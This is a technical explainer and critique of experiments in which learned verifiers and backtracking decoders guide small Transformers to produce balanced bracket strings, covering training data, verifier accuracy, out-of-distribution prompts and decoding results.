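Calculating the correct next-token probabilities directly is harder. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that this is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a problem like the knapsack above, even when the only constraint is that the text must end at a given length. The proof uses generators constructed for the purpose, so it doesn't show that any particular trained model is this difficult. It does show that the probabilities can be hard to calculate even when the constraint is easy to check. Ten lines of code can check whether a bracket prefix is completable, but its value has to be calculated separately for each generator. For coin flips, one can count the valid completions of each prefix, but a Transformer's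 next-token probabilities may depend on the entire prefix, and there is no general shortcut for adding up all the possible continuations.

An estimate of the chance of success may be good enough. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to predict this chance from the parser's current state and the next token. The training data were 1,000 of the generator's outputs per grammar, each labelled valid or invalid. Using the predictions to adjust the masked probabilities brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking alone.

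## Building the task: training strings, generator and unfamiliar prompts

The experiment needs ordinary bracket strings for training the generator and unusual ones that will sometimes make it fail. Botta and colleagues produce both with one sampling procedure that has two adjustable numbers, *p* and *q*.

### Sampling a balanced string

The procedure writes a string of fixed even length *D* from left to right. What it does at each position depends on how many brackets are open:

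- If none are open, it opens one, which is square with probability *p* and round with probability 1 − *p*.
- If there are as many open brackets as positions left, it closes the one on top of the stack. Anything else would make the string impossible to finish.
- Otherwise, it opens a new bracket with probability *q* (again square with probability *p*) or closes the top one with probability 1 − *q*.

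The stack determines the type of every closing bracket, so the procedure can only produce balanced strings. The table shows the steps that generate `([])()`, with *D* = 6, *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5.

| Position | Open brackets | Positions left | Step | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 6 | must open, picks `(` | 0.8 |
| 2 | `(` | 5 | opens `[` | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| 3 | `([` | 4 | closes with `]` | 0.5 |
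| 4 | `(` | 3 | closes with `)` | 0.5 |
| 5 | none | 2 | must open, picks `(` | 0.8 |
| 6 | `(` | 1 | must close with `)` | 1 |

Multiplying the last column gives this string a probability of 0.016. In general, take a prefix with *k* opening brackets, of which *m* are square. If *a* of the openings and *b* of the closings happened at positions where the procedure was free to do either, the prefix has probability

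$$p^{m}(1-p)^{k-m}\,q^{a}(1-q)^{b}$$

The value of *p* affects only the types of the brackets, and *q* affects only where they open and close. A larger *q* gives deeper nesting. With *D* = 32, about one string in 33,000 starts with 16 opening brackets in a row, the deepest nesting possible at that length, when *q* = 0.5, compared with about one in five when *q* = 0.9.

### The generator

For training, Botta and colleagues set *D* = 32, *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5. Each string then has 16 opening brackets, of which 3.2 are square on average. On these strings they trained from scratch a Transformer with six layers, eight attention heads per layer and a width of 512 (the number of values that represent each position inside the network). If its layers have the usual proportions, the model has roughly 19 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The other training settings were ordinary,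 with batches of 32 strings, a learning rate of 0.0003 after 100 warm-up steps, weight decay of 0.1, and a running average of the weights to smooth out fluctuations.

The trained generator reached 100% accuracy on its training data and on validation strings from the same distribution. This presumably means that its strings were valid. It couldn't have predicted every token, because the sampling procedure randomizes when a bracket opens and which type it is.

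Memorisation can't explain this result, because there are 2.3 trillion valid strings (35,357,670 ways to arrange 16 pairs, the 16th Catalan number, times 2^16 choices of bracket type). The procedure favours some of them, but even the most common ones, which contain only round brackets, each turn up about once in 1.2 million samples. A model that had learned to close everything with `)` would also usually fail, because although most closing brackets are round, only 2.8% of strings contain no square ones.

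So the generator must have learned something that works on new strings, but it might not be the matching rule itself. For instance, a network could track the stack well most of the time and output the more common bracket when its estimate of the stack is uncertain. On strings like the training ones, that bracket would usually be right.

### Making a prompt unfamiliar

To get unusual prompts, Botta and colleagues raise *p* from 0.2 to 0.8, so that most brackets are square, and take prefixes of 25 to 31 brackets, with each length equally likely. The generator completes each prefix, and the completion is correct if the whole 32-bracket string is balanced.

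The matching rule is the same for both bracket types. Swapping the round and square brackets in a square-heavy prompt gives a prompt of the same shape that is typical of the training data. A generator that had learned the rule without regard to type would do equally well on both. If it does worse on the square-heavy version, the mix of types must be the cause, since the length, depth and distance between matching brackets are the same.

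This argument requires *q* to be the same for the prompts as for the training strings. The paper gives only the new value of *p*, but the natural reading is that *q* stayed at 0.5. The factors involving *q* then cancel, and the probability of a given prefix under the prompt distribution, divided by its probability in training, is

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{m}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^{k-m}=4^{\,2m-k}$$

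Prompts with 16 opening brackets have 12.8 square ones on average. A prefix with 13 square ones out of 16 is about a million (4^10) times as likely among prompts as in training. Among prefixes with all 16 openings, about 60% of those drawn with *p* = 0.8 (prompts) have at least 13 square ones, compared with about one in four million of those drawn with *p* = 0.2 (training). So the generator will have seen very few such strings in training, if any.

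Some prompts are less unusual. When exactly half the openings are square, the ratio is 4^0 = 1, so the prefix is as likely in training as among the prompts. About 0.7% of prompts with 16 openings have half or fewer of them square. These prompts barely affect the average, but they make "out-of-distribution" a better description of the set than of each prompt in it.

The completions are very short. A prompt of 25 to 31 brackets leaves only one to seven to write, and often little choice about them. The number of valid completions depends on how many brackets are still open:

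| Prompt length | Brackets to write | Open brackets | Valid completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 112 / 56 / 12 / 1 |
| 28 | 4 | 0 / 2 / 4 | 8 / 6 / 1 |
| 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One prompt in seven has 31 brackets, and there the whole task is to name the partner of the one bracket still open. Prompts this long have an advantage, since the experimenter controls most of the string and the generator has little room to steer it back towards familiar patterns. But they say little about errors that build up over a long output. A generator that fails on 2.4% of prompts with an average of four brackets to write would, at the same rate per bracket, fail on about 18% of 32-bracket strings. (The rate would probably not stay the same, so this is only a rough guide.)

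### Other kinds of unfamiliarity

Changing the mix of brackets is one of several ways to take a generator outside its training data, and the others test different abilities.

Botta and colleagues adapted their string distribution from Wen and colleagues, who tested their models on strings longer than any in training. Errors on longer strings can come from how a Transformer encodes position, and the fixed length of 32 rules out that source of error.

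Deeper nesting would test memory. An experimenter could keep *p* fixed and raise *q* from 0.5 to 0.9, which would give strings with the same length and mix of bracket types but far more brackets open at once. The generator would have to keep track of them all, and it might make errors by losing count as well as by confusing types.

A new mix of bracket types changes how often a guess based on frequency is right, so these prompts test whether the generator looks up the type of the bracket it is closing. The generator can still count depth exactly as it did in training, because depth doesn't depend on type. The test is therefore fairly narrow, and good results wouldn't show that a generator or a verifier can handle longer or deeper strings.

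### How often the generator fails

Botta and colleagues report two different accuracies for the generator on these prompts, both with nucleus sampling at 0.9. When they introduce the prompts, they give 94.23%. Later, they sample 10,000 new prompts from the same distribution and, with no verifier, count an average of 240 errors over five runs, which is an accuracy of 97.6%.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Random variation could produce a gap this large only if the first figure came from about a hundred prompts or fewer. But the same set of prompts supplied the 441 failures that the researchers later used to train the verifier, so at a failure rate of 5.77% it would have contained about 7,600 prompts. The two figures might come from different training runs or checkpoints, though the paper doesn't mention one. The 97.6% figure is the better baseline for judging the verifier because the paper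 reports it alongside the results with the verifier, on prompts sampled in the same way.

With plain sampling, the average rises to 462 errors in 10,000, or 95.4% accuracy. Nucleus sampling therefore removes nearly half of the errors without any verifier. In these cases, the generator assigned high probability to the right bracket, but the decoder sampled an unlikely wrong one. The remaining errors are more serious. At a setting of 0.9, a wrong bracket can survive only if the tokens ranked above it have a combined probability below 0.9, so the generator must have been either uncertain or wrong.

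Either way, the generator is right on well over 90% of prompts. Removing every error would raise accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points over nucleus sampling, so the error count is a much more sensitive measure than accuracy.

### Which bracket was rare?

There is also some doubt about which bracket type was the rare one. According to the text of the paper, square brackets were rare in training and common in the prompts. However, Botta and colleagues also print a sample of the errors that remained when they decoded with a verifier, and these point the other way. One of the strings is

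`(()(()((()([]([]))))())()(()())`

The prompt has 31 brackets, and 14 of its 16 opening brackets are round. Only the first bracket is still open, and it is round, so the string must end in `)`, but the generator gave `]` a probability of 0.997.

At least the first 25 brackets of this string come from the prompt. They contain 13 openings, 11 of them round. If the prompts had *p* = 0.8 for square brackets, a prefix with 13 openings would have two or fewer square ones about once in 940,000 times. Two other printed errors look much the same. Of the 16 openings, 13 are round in one string and 14 in the other. In both, the last bracket again has to close the first, and the generator again wrote `]`, once with a probability of 0.995 and once with 0.52.

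Rohatgi and colleagues, who reused the code, describe training data that fits these errors. In their account, square brackets have a probability of 0.8 in training and round ones 0.2, and the unfamiliar prompts have many round brackets. The generator would then be replacing the bracket that was rare in training with the one that was common. The text of the first paper most likely has the labels the wrong way round, although only checking the code that produced the strings could settle it.

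This does not affect the results, because the rule treats the two types alike and swapping their names throughout gives the same experiment with the same shift. It does matter to anyone who reads the printed errors or tries to reproduce them.

The probabilities in these examples are more informative than the labels. When the generator gives the wrong bracket a probability of 0.997, drawing the same token again would produce the correct one at most about three times in a thousand. Backtracking is meant for such cases, but if the prompt leaves only one bracket to write, there are no earlier generated tokens to change.

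### Prompts chosen for their difficulty

Rohatgi and colleagues also trained a Transformer on strings of 32 brackets of two types, and it was nearly perfect on familiar prefixes. But they chose their unfamiliar prompts differently. For one experiment, they used a single prefix of 16 round brackets, picked at random from those on which the generator rarely succeeded. At most one training string in 390,000 starts with 16 round brackets, because such a prefix has at least eight openings and each opening is round with probability 0.2. For another experiment, they picked 12 prefixes at random from those the generator completed correctly between 1% and 10% of the time.

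These prompts leave 16 brackets to write instead of one to seven. Depending on how many brackets are open, a prompt can have up to 439,296 valid completions, compared with at most 112 in the first paper. The generator therefore has much more room to make an early error and carry it forward, and it makes more sense to measure how varied a decoder's valid strings are. There is also more for a verifier to do, because at a generator accuracy of 1% to 10%, whole-string rejection needs 10 to 100 attempts on average, or 160 to 1,600 generator calls, for each valid string.

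The accuracy is low because of how the researchers selected the prompts, so it does not estimate the generator's accuracy on round-heavy prompts in general. Botta and colleagues sampled their prompts without regard to whether the generator would fail, so their error counts estimate an average over unusual prompts of that kind. If prefixes like the 12 difficult ones are rare, a method could do very well on those 12 and still make little difference to that average.

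## Training the verifier: labels, features and what it learns to predict

Botta and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a string contains an error, while Rohatgi and colleagues trained networks to estimate how often the generator will succeed from a given prefix.

### Learning from the first error

Botta and colleagues began with 441 prompts that the generator had completed incorrectly. A rule-based parser found the first error in each failed string and cut off everything after it. For example, if the generator continued `([()` with `)`, the parser would keep `([())`, because the last bracket should have been `]`. These shortened strings got the label 0.

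Another 441 strings, which had no errors, got the label 1. They had the same spread of lengths, so the classifier couldn't score well by measuring length. They came from the sampling procedure that produced the prompts, not from the generator's successful completions.

The classifier takes as input the 512 numbers in the generator's last layer at the last bracket of the string, rather than the brackets themselves. The generator already computes these numbers to predict the next token. A single linear layer, a 512-by-2 matrix, turns them into a score for each label, which adds almost no computation to generation.

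One layer may be enough because the incorrect strings form just a few clusters in a two-dimensional plot of these representations. They may cluster this way because the generator trained only on balanced strings, so a wrong bracket creates an input unlike anything in its training data and may produce unusual activations. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

The researchers used 792 of the 882 strings for training and 90 for validation. Only the validation score is informative, since a linear layer with 512 inputs could almost always fit 792 examples perfectly even if the labels were random. Validation accuracy averaged 93% over ten repetitions, with a reported standard error of 3.9%. If that figure is a standard error, individual runs varied by about 12 percentage points, when samples of 90 should vary by only about 3. It may instead be the spread between runs, but 93% is a rough estimate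 either way.

Every string labelled 0 starts with a prefix on which the generator failed, while the strings labelled 1 start with ordinary prefixes. This is a weakness in the training set, because a classifier can separate the two groups by detecting prefixes that are hard for the generator instead of detecting wrong last brackets.

One of the paper's checks suggests that the verifier rejects some prefixes that contain no error. Botta and colleagues removed the wrong last bracket from each failed string, used what was left as prompts, and recorded the prefixes that the verifier rejected during decoding. They then had the generator finish those prefixes without backtracking. When the decoder could backtrack only once per prompt, the generator finished 29% to 34% of the rejected prefixes correctly. No continuation can repair a prefix that contains an error, so those rejections were false alarms.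 This assumes that the recorded prefixes include the bracket that triggered the rejection, as the paper's description implies. Without any verifier, the generator completed 33% of the original prompts correctly, so the rejected prefixes were about as hard as the average prompt in the set.

The researchers concluded from the low accuracy that the backtracks were necessary. The low accuracy does confirm that the prefixes were difficult, but a verifier that rejected every hard prefix, right or wrong, would give much the same result. A better training set would include each hard prefix twice, once ending in the wrong bracket and once in the right one, which a short program could supply. The verifier would then have to use the last bracket to tell the two apart.

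### Learning the chance of success

Rohatgi and colleagues fit a value function to the outcomes of sampled completions, a method known as regression on Monte Carlo rollouts. The generator completes a prompt *x* many times, and a program gives each finished string a reward *r* of 1 if it is balanced and 0 if it isn't. Every prefix of a string receives the reward of the whole string. For each length *h*, a network *V_h* then learns to predict the reward from the first *h* tokens of the completion, by minimising the squared error over *N* samples:

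$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(V_h\big(x,\,y^{(i)}_{1:h}\big)-r^{(i)}\right)^2$$

Squared error is suitable because predicting the average reward minimises it. If a prefix occurs in ten samples and three of them succeed, predicting 0.3 gives a total error of 2.1, compared with 3 for predicting 0 and 7 for predicting 1. With enough samples and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the generator's true success rate from that prefix.

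This recipe needs only an outcome verifier, so it also works where nobody can judge unfinished output. But the labels are noisy. If the generator writes fifteen good brackets and one bad one, every prefix gets a 0, including those before the mistake. It takes many samples to average out this noise.

The bracket task uses a separate small network for each length. Each network has one hidden layer of 64 units and is trained for 40 passes over 10,000 completions. Its input is the string itself, one-hot encoded (each token becomes a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which token it is), so the network can't use anything the generator has computed about nesting.

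In the experiment that measured accuracy, all 10,000 completions continued the same 16-bracket prompt. The generator completed this prompt correctly 2.8% of the time, so the training data would have contained only about 280 successes. A low squared error is therefore weak evidence that a network is useful, since a network that always predicted 0.028 would have an average squared error of 0.027.

Someone who only wanted valid completions of that prompt would already have had about 280 before training began. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training a verifier for a single prompt saves work, but it is a good way to compare decoders that share an imperfect verifier.

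### Already wrong, still completable, likely to succeed

A process verifier could predict whether a prefix already contains a mismatched bracket, whether it can still be completed, or whether this generator is likely to complete it. The table shows how these predictions can differ for strings of eight brackets. The nonzero probabilities are invented.

| Prefix | Already mismatched? | Still completable? | Generator's chance of success |
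|---|---|---|---|
| `([)` | yes | no | 0 |
| `([(([` | no | no | 0 |
| `([()]()` | no | yes | 0.003 |
| `([` | no | yes | 0.9 |

The prefix `([(([` is the earlier example with too many brackets open. In `([()]()` a single `)` would complete the string, but the generator almost always writes `]`. The number for this prefix is based on a real error from the previous section, where the generator gave the wrong closing bracket a probability of 0.997. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 would discard every other token, so the chance of success would be exactly 0. The value of a prefix therefore depends on the decoder settings as well as the generator.

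In a footnote, Rohatgi and colleagues contrast their value function with the usual one in reinforcement learning, which gives the reward of the best possible completion. When rewards are 0 or 1, the usual function equals 1 exactly when the prefix can be completed correctly, so it is the same as Botta and colleagues' ideal process verifier.

The difference between mismatched and uncompletable strings hardly arises in the first paper's experiment. When Botta and colleagues analysed 225 errors that remained after decoding with the verifier, 222 were wrong closing brackets, 3 were strings that ended too early, and none came from opening too many brackets.

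A prefix such as `([()]()` can still be completed correctly, but the generator is likely to fail from there. An accurate value function gives the prefix a low probability of success, so a decoder can detect the likely failure before the generator writes a wrong bracket.

A verifier can predict failure before generation starts, when there is no error to detect yet. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a linear classifier on a language model's activations at the end of a programming prompt to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass. The classifier gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 88% of the time. Prompt length alone achieved 66%, so it is important to match or correct for length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained similar classifiers to predict either a success rate, using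 squared error, or whether the majority answer was correct, using a classification loss.

### What 93% accuracy means when errors are rare

Half of the strings used to train and validate the first paper's verifier contained an error. Errors are far rarer during decoding, so a rejection is more likely to be a false alarm there than in training.

As an illustration, suppose the verifier checks the prefix after each new bracket on 10,000 of the paper's unfamiliar prompts, with an average of four brackets left to write. That makes 40,000 checks. Suppose also that 240 of them come right after an error, and that the verifier is right 93% of the time both on these prefixes and on the rest. The generator made 240 errors with nucleus sampling and no verifier.

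| | Verifier rejects | Verifier accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 223 | 17 | 240 |
| No error | 2,783 | 36,977 | 39,760 |

The verifier catches nearly all the errors, but only 7% of its rejections are correct. With the same false-positive and false-negative rates, 93% of its rejections would be correct on the validation set.

The true number of false alarms could be quite different, because the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for strings with and without errors. It could be as low as zero if all the verifier's mistakes were missed errors, in which case it would catch 86% of errors, or as high as about 5,600 if they were all false alarms. Each validation set has only about 45 error-free strings, so it is hard even to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 5%. The verifier would make no false alarms on a set that size 64% of the time if its rate were 1%, and 10%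 of the time if it were 5%.

A false alarm does less damage here than in applications such as medical screening, because the decoder erases a few good brackets and the generator usually replaces them with other good ones. But each false alarm requires extra generator calls and uses up one of a limited number of backtracks.

One remedy is to require more certainty before rejecting a prefix. In the example, error-free prefixes outnumber those with errors by 166 to 1. If a verifier is trained on equal numbers of each and is well calibrated for such balanced data, it has to put the probability of an error at 99.4% before an error is actually as likely as not. In their experiment on code, Botta and colleagues found it better to reject a prefix when its score for being correct fell below 0.1 than below 0.5.

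It also helps to validate the verifier on data with realistic proportions of successes and failures. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a classifier trained on equal numbers of each but tested on data that keep their natural proportions, with successes making up 17% of cases for one language model and 28% for another.

The problem is reversed when successes are rare. Suppose a generator completes a prompt correctly 2.8% of the time, as on the hard prompt above, and an outcome verifier judges each new attempt correctly 93% of the time. If the decoder resamples until the verifier accepts a string, about 72% of the accepted strings will be wrong.

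### Prompts that are unfamiliar to the generator but not to the verifier

Botta and colleagues tested their verifier on 10,000 new prompts that were out-of-distribution for the generator but not for the verifier, whose training data came from prompts with the same mix of brackets and the same lengths.

The result is still useful because someone who knows what kind of prompt causes errors, and can collect a few hundred failures, can train a verifier with little compute and leave the generator unchanged. It provides little evidence about how a verifier would perform on kinds of prompts that nobody anticipated. Botta and colleagues expect a verifier's accuracy to depend on how unusual its input is.

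Training and test match even more closely in the second paper. Rohatgi and colleagues trained the verifier, a value function, on completions of one prompt and then used it to decode that same prompt. They repeated this for 12 prompts, but never used a value function trained on one prompt to decode another. The prompts were hard for the generator, and each verifier had 10,000 training examples from the prompt it would be used on.

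Even when the prompt stays the same, the verifier's inputs can shift, because a decoder guided by a verifier reaches different prefixes from the generator alone. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with strings of coin flips. A string earns a reward only if its first half is all zeros, and one secret second half earns far more than any other. Their example value function is exact for the first half but contains no information about the secret. With 32 flips, the generator starts with 16 zeros once in 65,536 samples, so the value function's errors after that point barely affect its average error on the generator's samples. But a decoder that follows the value function always reaches those 16 zeros, and then has no guidance for the second half. The correct distribution gives the string with the secret second half at least half of the probability, yet for any decoder that relies on this value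 function, there is some secret that it would find at most once in 65,536 attempts.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, analyse labels like those of the first paper, which mark the first faulty step in a chain of reasoning. If one of |*H*| candidate verifiers is perfect, then choosing any candidate that fits

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

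labelled examples gives an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, a 7% error rate and 95% confidence, that is about 240 examples, so it is not surprising that a few hundred failures can be enough for a simple task. (The formula doesn't apply directly to the linear verifier, which has infinitely many possible settings.)

The guarantee covers only new examples from the same distribution. Balcan and colleagues point out that it fails if a generator replaces a rejected step and tries again, as backtracking decoders do. The new attempts may be unlike the training examples, and each one is another chance for an error to get through. Balcan and colleagues also define a stronger, "trustable" verifier, which accepts no faulty reasoning on most problems. It still works if the generator reasons differently, but only if the kind of problem stays the same.

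### How other learned verifiers generalise

Research on larger models suggests that a verifier's performance on new inputs depends heavily on what has changed. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied verifiers with the same basic design as the one for brackets, a linear layer on top of a language model's activations. They show that if the activations are fixed, one training step on a good response and a bad one changes the score of a new response in proportion to

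$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{good}} - h_{\text{bad}} \rangle$$

where each *h* is the vector of activations for a response. The score rises if the new response's activations align better with those of the good response than with those of the bad one. Applied to brackets, this means that the verifier can recognise a new kind of error only if the generator represents it much like the errors in the training data.

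In one experiment by Razin and colleagues, verifiers learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement to ones that disagreed. When the responses were reworded, the linear verifiers still ranked every pair correctly. Another design, which scores a response by how much training has raised its probability, ranked only 2% correctly. With a larger change, such as moving from general chat to maths and code, the linear design had no clear advantage.

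Other studies also find that linear classifiers can fail on tasks unlike those they were trained on. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained them on trivia questions to predict whether a language model would answer correctly. On school maths problems, their predictions stayed near chance however many trivia questions they were trained on. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that such classifiers transfer between similar tasks but fail across very different ones.

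A verifier's score doesn't always drop much on unfamiliar material, and sometimes it doesn't drop at all. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested verifiers that check translations into formal logic. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a process verifier scored 0.756 on familiar material. Its scores on six unfamiliar datasets ranged from 0.559 to 0.797, and three of them were higher than its score on familiar material. A generative verifier, in which a language model writes the verdict, scored higher than the process verifier on all six, though it reached only 0.642 on the hardest.

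Precise labels may help a verifier generalise. Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, describe an earlier method, FOVER, which uses formal proof tools to mark errors in each step of a solution to a symbolic task, much as the parser does for brackets. Verifiers trained on these tasks also improved results on various other reasoning tests. Rahman and Alsharari note that nobody had explained why, and propose a theoretical bound on the error.

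A verifier's inputs can also shift because the generator changes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that this happens when developers keep training a generator against a fixed verifier, which makes the verifier's scores less reliable. The generators in the bracket experiments stay fixed, so the problem doesn't arise there. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) tested this kind of shift with verifiers written as short Python programs. Programs developed on GPT-4.1's outputs often worked on other language models' outputs too, although the results varied more.

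### A test that shifts the verifier's inputs

The missing test would change a setting that stayed fixed in the verifier's training data. One could train the verifier as Botta and colleagues did, then test it on more deeply nested prompts, one of the shifts suggested in the previous section. Missed errors and false alarms could be counted separately, at their natural frequencies.

Two comparisons would help interpret the result. Decoding the same prompts with the exact rule-based verifier would separate the learned verifier's faults from those of the generator and the decoder. Training a second verifier on deeply nested prompts would also help, because the gap between the two learned verifiers would measure how much the shift hurts performance.

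One could train the value functions of Rohatgi and colleagues on completions of 11 of the hard prompts and test them on the twelfth. The existing networks would probably fail this test. Each was trained on a single prompt, so it could not learn how the brackets left open in a prompt determine which closing brackets are correct. If a new prompt left different brackets open, the network would still favour closing brackets that suited the old one.

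One could also train a verifier on one generator's errors and test it on the errors of another generator initialized with different random weights. This would work for the networks that read the brackets directly. The linear verifier would need retraining, because the 512 activations of one generator do not correspond to those of another.

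## Decoding with a fixed backtracking budget: results and controls

Botta and colleagues used their trained verifier in a decoder that can backtrack and rewrite up to a fixed number of times per prompt, called the quota *Q*. Each time it backtracks, it erases a fixed number of tokens, called the stride *B*.

### One string, step by step

The decoder samples a token from the generator, appends it, and runs the verifier on the result. If the verifier accepts, the decoder samples the next token. If the verifier rejects, the decoder erases the last *B* tokens, lowers *Q* by one, and writes *B* new tokens greedily, taking the generator's most probable token each time. Then it goes back to sampling. The table shows an invented run with the prompt `[()`, a total length of 8, *Q* = 2 and *B* = 2.

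| Step | What the decoder does | Generated so far | Backtracks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | samples `(`, verifier accepts | `(` | 2 |
| 2 | samples `]`, verifier rejects | `(]` | 2 |
| 3 | erases two tokens | nothing | 1 |
| 4 | refills greedily with `]` and `(` | `](` | 1 |
| 5 | samples `)`, verifier accepts | `]()` | 1 |
| 6 | samples `(`, verifier accepts | `]()(` | 1 |
| 7 | samples `)`, verifier accepts | `]()()` | 1 |

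The finished string is `[()]()()`. Writing its last five brackets took seven calls to the generator, because the decoder threw two away.

The verifier doesn't check the refilled tokens as the decoder writes them; the next check comes after the next sampled token. Once the decoder has used up its backtracking quota, it samples the rest of the sequence without checks.

Botta and colleagues refill greedily because they think unusual prefixes cause the generator's mistakes, and the most probable tokens should give a prefix more typical for the generator. The greedy choice matters a great deal, although their slides on the paper describe the step simply as resampling the last *B* positions.

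The greedy step can also put the same error back. In the earlier example `([()]()`, the generator gives the wrong bracket `]` by far the highest probability, so the greedy step writes `]` again even if a perfect verifier rejects it.

### Prefixes where the generator had failed

The first test used the failed strings from the verifier's training set with the wrong last bracket removed. Without a verifier, the generator completed 33.1% of these prefixes correctly with nucleus sampling at 0.9 and 33.4% with greedy decoding.

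Botta and colleagues first forced one backtrack on every prefix and then continued with nucleus sampling. Erasing one token raised accuracy to 36.6%, two to 43.8%, four to 59.1% and eight to 79.0%. The generator evidently does better when it can rewrite the brackets leading up to the difficult point. They then let the verifier decide when to backtrack:

| | *B* = 2 | *B* = 4 | *B* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
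| *Q* = 1 | 42.1% | 50.0% | 60.4% |
| *Q* = 2 | 45.7% | 63.4% | 76.2% |
| *Q* = 4 | 51.8% | 76.2% | 92.1% |

The best result came from the largest budget they tried, so accuracy may not have peaked.

The paper doesn't give the number of prefixes used for this table, but all nine accuracies correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 164 (92.1% is 151 of 164, for example), so the test set very likely has 164 prefixes. Only 90 strings were held out when the verifier was trained. If the 164 prefixes came from the 441 failures, as the paper's definition implies, the verifier had trained on at least 74 of the strings they were taken from.

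### Were the backtracks necessary?

To check this, Botta and colleagues collected the prefixes that the verifier had rejected and had the generator finish them without backtracking. With *Q* = 4 and *B* = 6, the generator finished 51% of the 489 rejected prefixes correctly with nucleus sampling and 52% with greedy decoding, compared with 92.1% for the decoder that could backtrack. Accuracy was also lower without backtracking at every other setting. They concluded that the rejected prefixes were hard for the generator and that the backtracks were necessary.

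But these figures mean that at least half of the rejections at the best setting were false alarms, compared with about a third at a quota of 1.

With a quota of 1, the decoder backtracked 163 times at every stride. If there were 164 prompts, the verifier rejected something on all but one of them, although the generator would have finished about 54 correctly without backtracking. A rule that always backtracked once would have done almost the same thing. This fits the weakness in the training set described in the previous section, which may have taught the verifier to recognise hard prefixes more than wrong brackets.

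### Did the decoder erase part of the prompt?

A decoder that backtracks should change only the text it has generated. The paper's pseudocode follows this rule by storing the prompt separately and erasing only from the generated text.

The test with forced backtracks can't have left the original prompts intact. Those prompts had at least 25 brackets, and a failed prefix has at most 31, so the generator wrote at most six brackets of the prefix. Erasing eight must therefore remove at least two from the original prompt.

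The runs guided by the verifier probably did the same, since the published accuracies are hard to explain otherwise. Suppose the decoder had treated the failed prefix as a fixed prompt, with *B* = 6. At most seven brackets were left to write, so the first rejection would erase everything the decoder had written, and the greedy refill would then write the rest of the string. (The exceptions are prefixes with seven brackets left, which would make up about 4% of the set if errors were spread evenly.) The decoder could then succeed only if the first sample was right, which has a probability of 33.1%, or if the greedy completion was right, which has a probability of 33.4%. Even with a perfect verifier, accuracy could not be much above 66.5%, but the reported figure is 92.1%.

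Refilling by random sampling, as the slides describe, wouldn't close the gap either. With *Q* = 4 the decoder gets five attempts. If each has a 33.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.669^5 = 86.6%. The true figure would be lower, because some prefixes are much harder than others and repeated attempts help least on those.

The results for a single backtrack are also consistent with those for forced strides if the decoder could erase part of the failed prefix. A stride of 4 would then remove the token just sampled and the three brackets before it. Accuracy with a single backtrack of that stride was 50.0%, between the results for forced strides of 2 (43.8%) and 4 (59.1%).

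Some of this erasing would be legitimate, because a failed prefix can end with brackets the generator wrote earlier. But a stride of 6 erases five brackets from the prefix, and the generator can have written all five only if the original prompt had 25 or 26 brackets. With a longer prompt, the decoder would be replacing some of the prompt's own brackets.

The scoring wouldn't reveal this, since it checks only whether the final string is balanced. If this happened, 92.1% is the rate at which the generator writes a balanced string after the decoder has removed the hardest part of the prefix. That is easier than completing the prompt as given, and it wouldn't be acceptable to someone who wants a particular piece of text finished. Checking the experiment's code or comparing each output with its prompt would show whether the decoder did this.

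### Results on new prompts

The main test used the 10,000 new prompts introduced earlier. Botta and colleagues ran it five times with *Q* = 4 and *B* = 4. The table gives the average number of errors and its standard error.

| Sampling | No verifier | With verifier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 240.0 ± 5.2 | 179.4 ± 1.0 | 25% |
| Plain | 461.8 ± 8.3 | 200.0 ± 3.2 | 57% |

With the verifier, accuracy rose to 98.2% for nucleus sampling and 98.0% for plain sampling. The verifier removes many more errors from plain sampling, but nucleus sampling alone also removes most of them. Compared with nucleus sampling alone, plain sampling with the verifier removes about 40 more errors, and nucleus sampling with the verifier removes 61 more.

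The improvement is too large to be due to chance in sampling, but the standard errors cover only the randomness in decoding. If each run had used fresh prompts, a count near 180 would have varied by about 13 from run to run, while the reported standard error implies a variation of about 2. The runs must therefore have shared one set of prompts. Nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers retrained the generator or the verifier between runs, so it is unknown how much the benefit would change with another generator or verifier.

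The gain is much smaller than on failed prefixes, where the failure rate fell from 66.9% to 23.8% with the same quota and stride. That is a reduction of nearly two-thirds, compared with a quarter here. The difference may be because the decoder kept the prompts intact in this test, as the pseudocode requires. The verifier may also have done better on prefixes it had trained on, or false alarms on easy prompts may have caused new errors.

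### Variety

To test whether the verifier made the output less varied, Botta and colleagues drew 100 new prompts of the same kind, completed each one ten times, and counted the distinct completions for each prompt.

| Decoder | Different completions out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling with verifier, *Q* = 4, *B* = 4 | 5.52 |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.9, no verifier | 5.47 |
| Plain sampling, no verifier | 5.84 |

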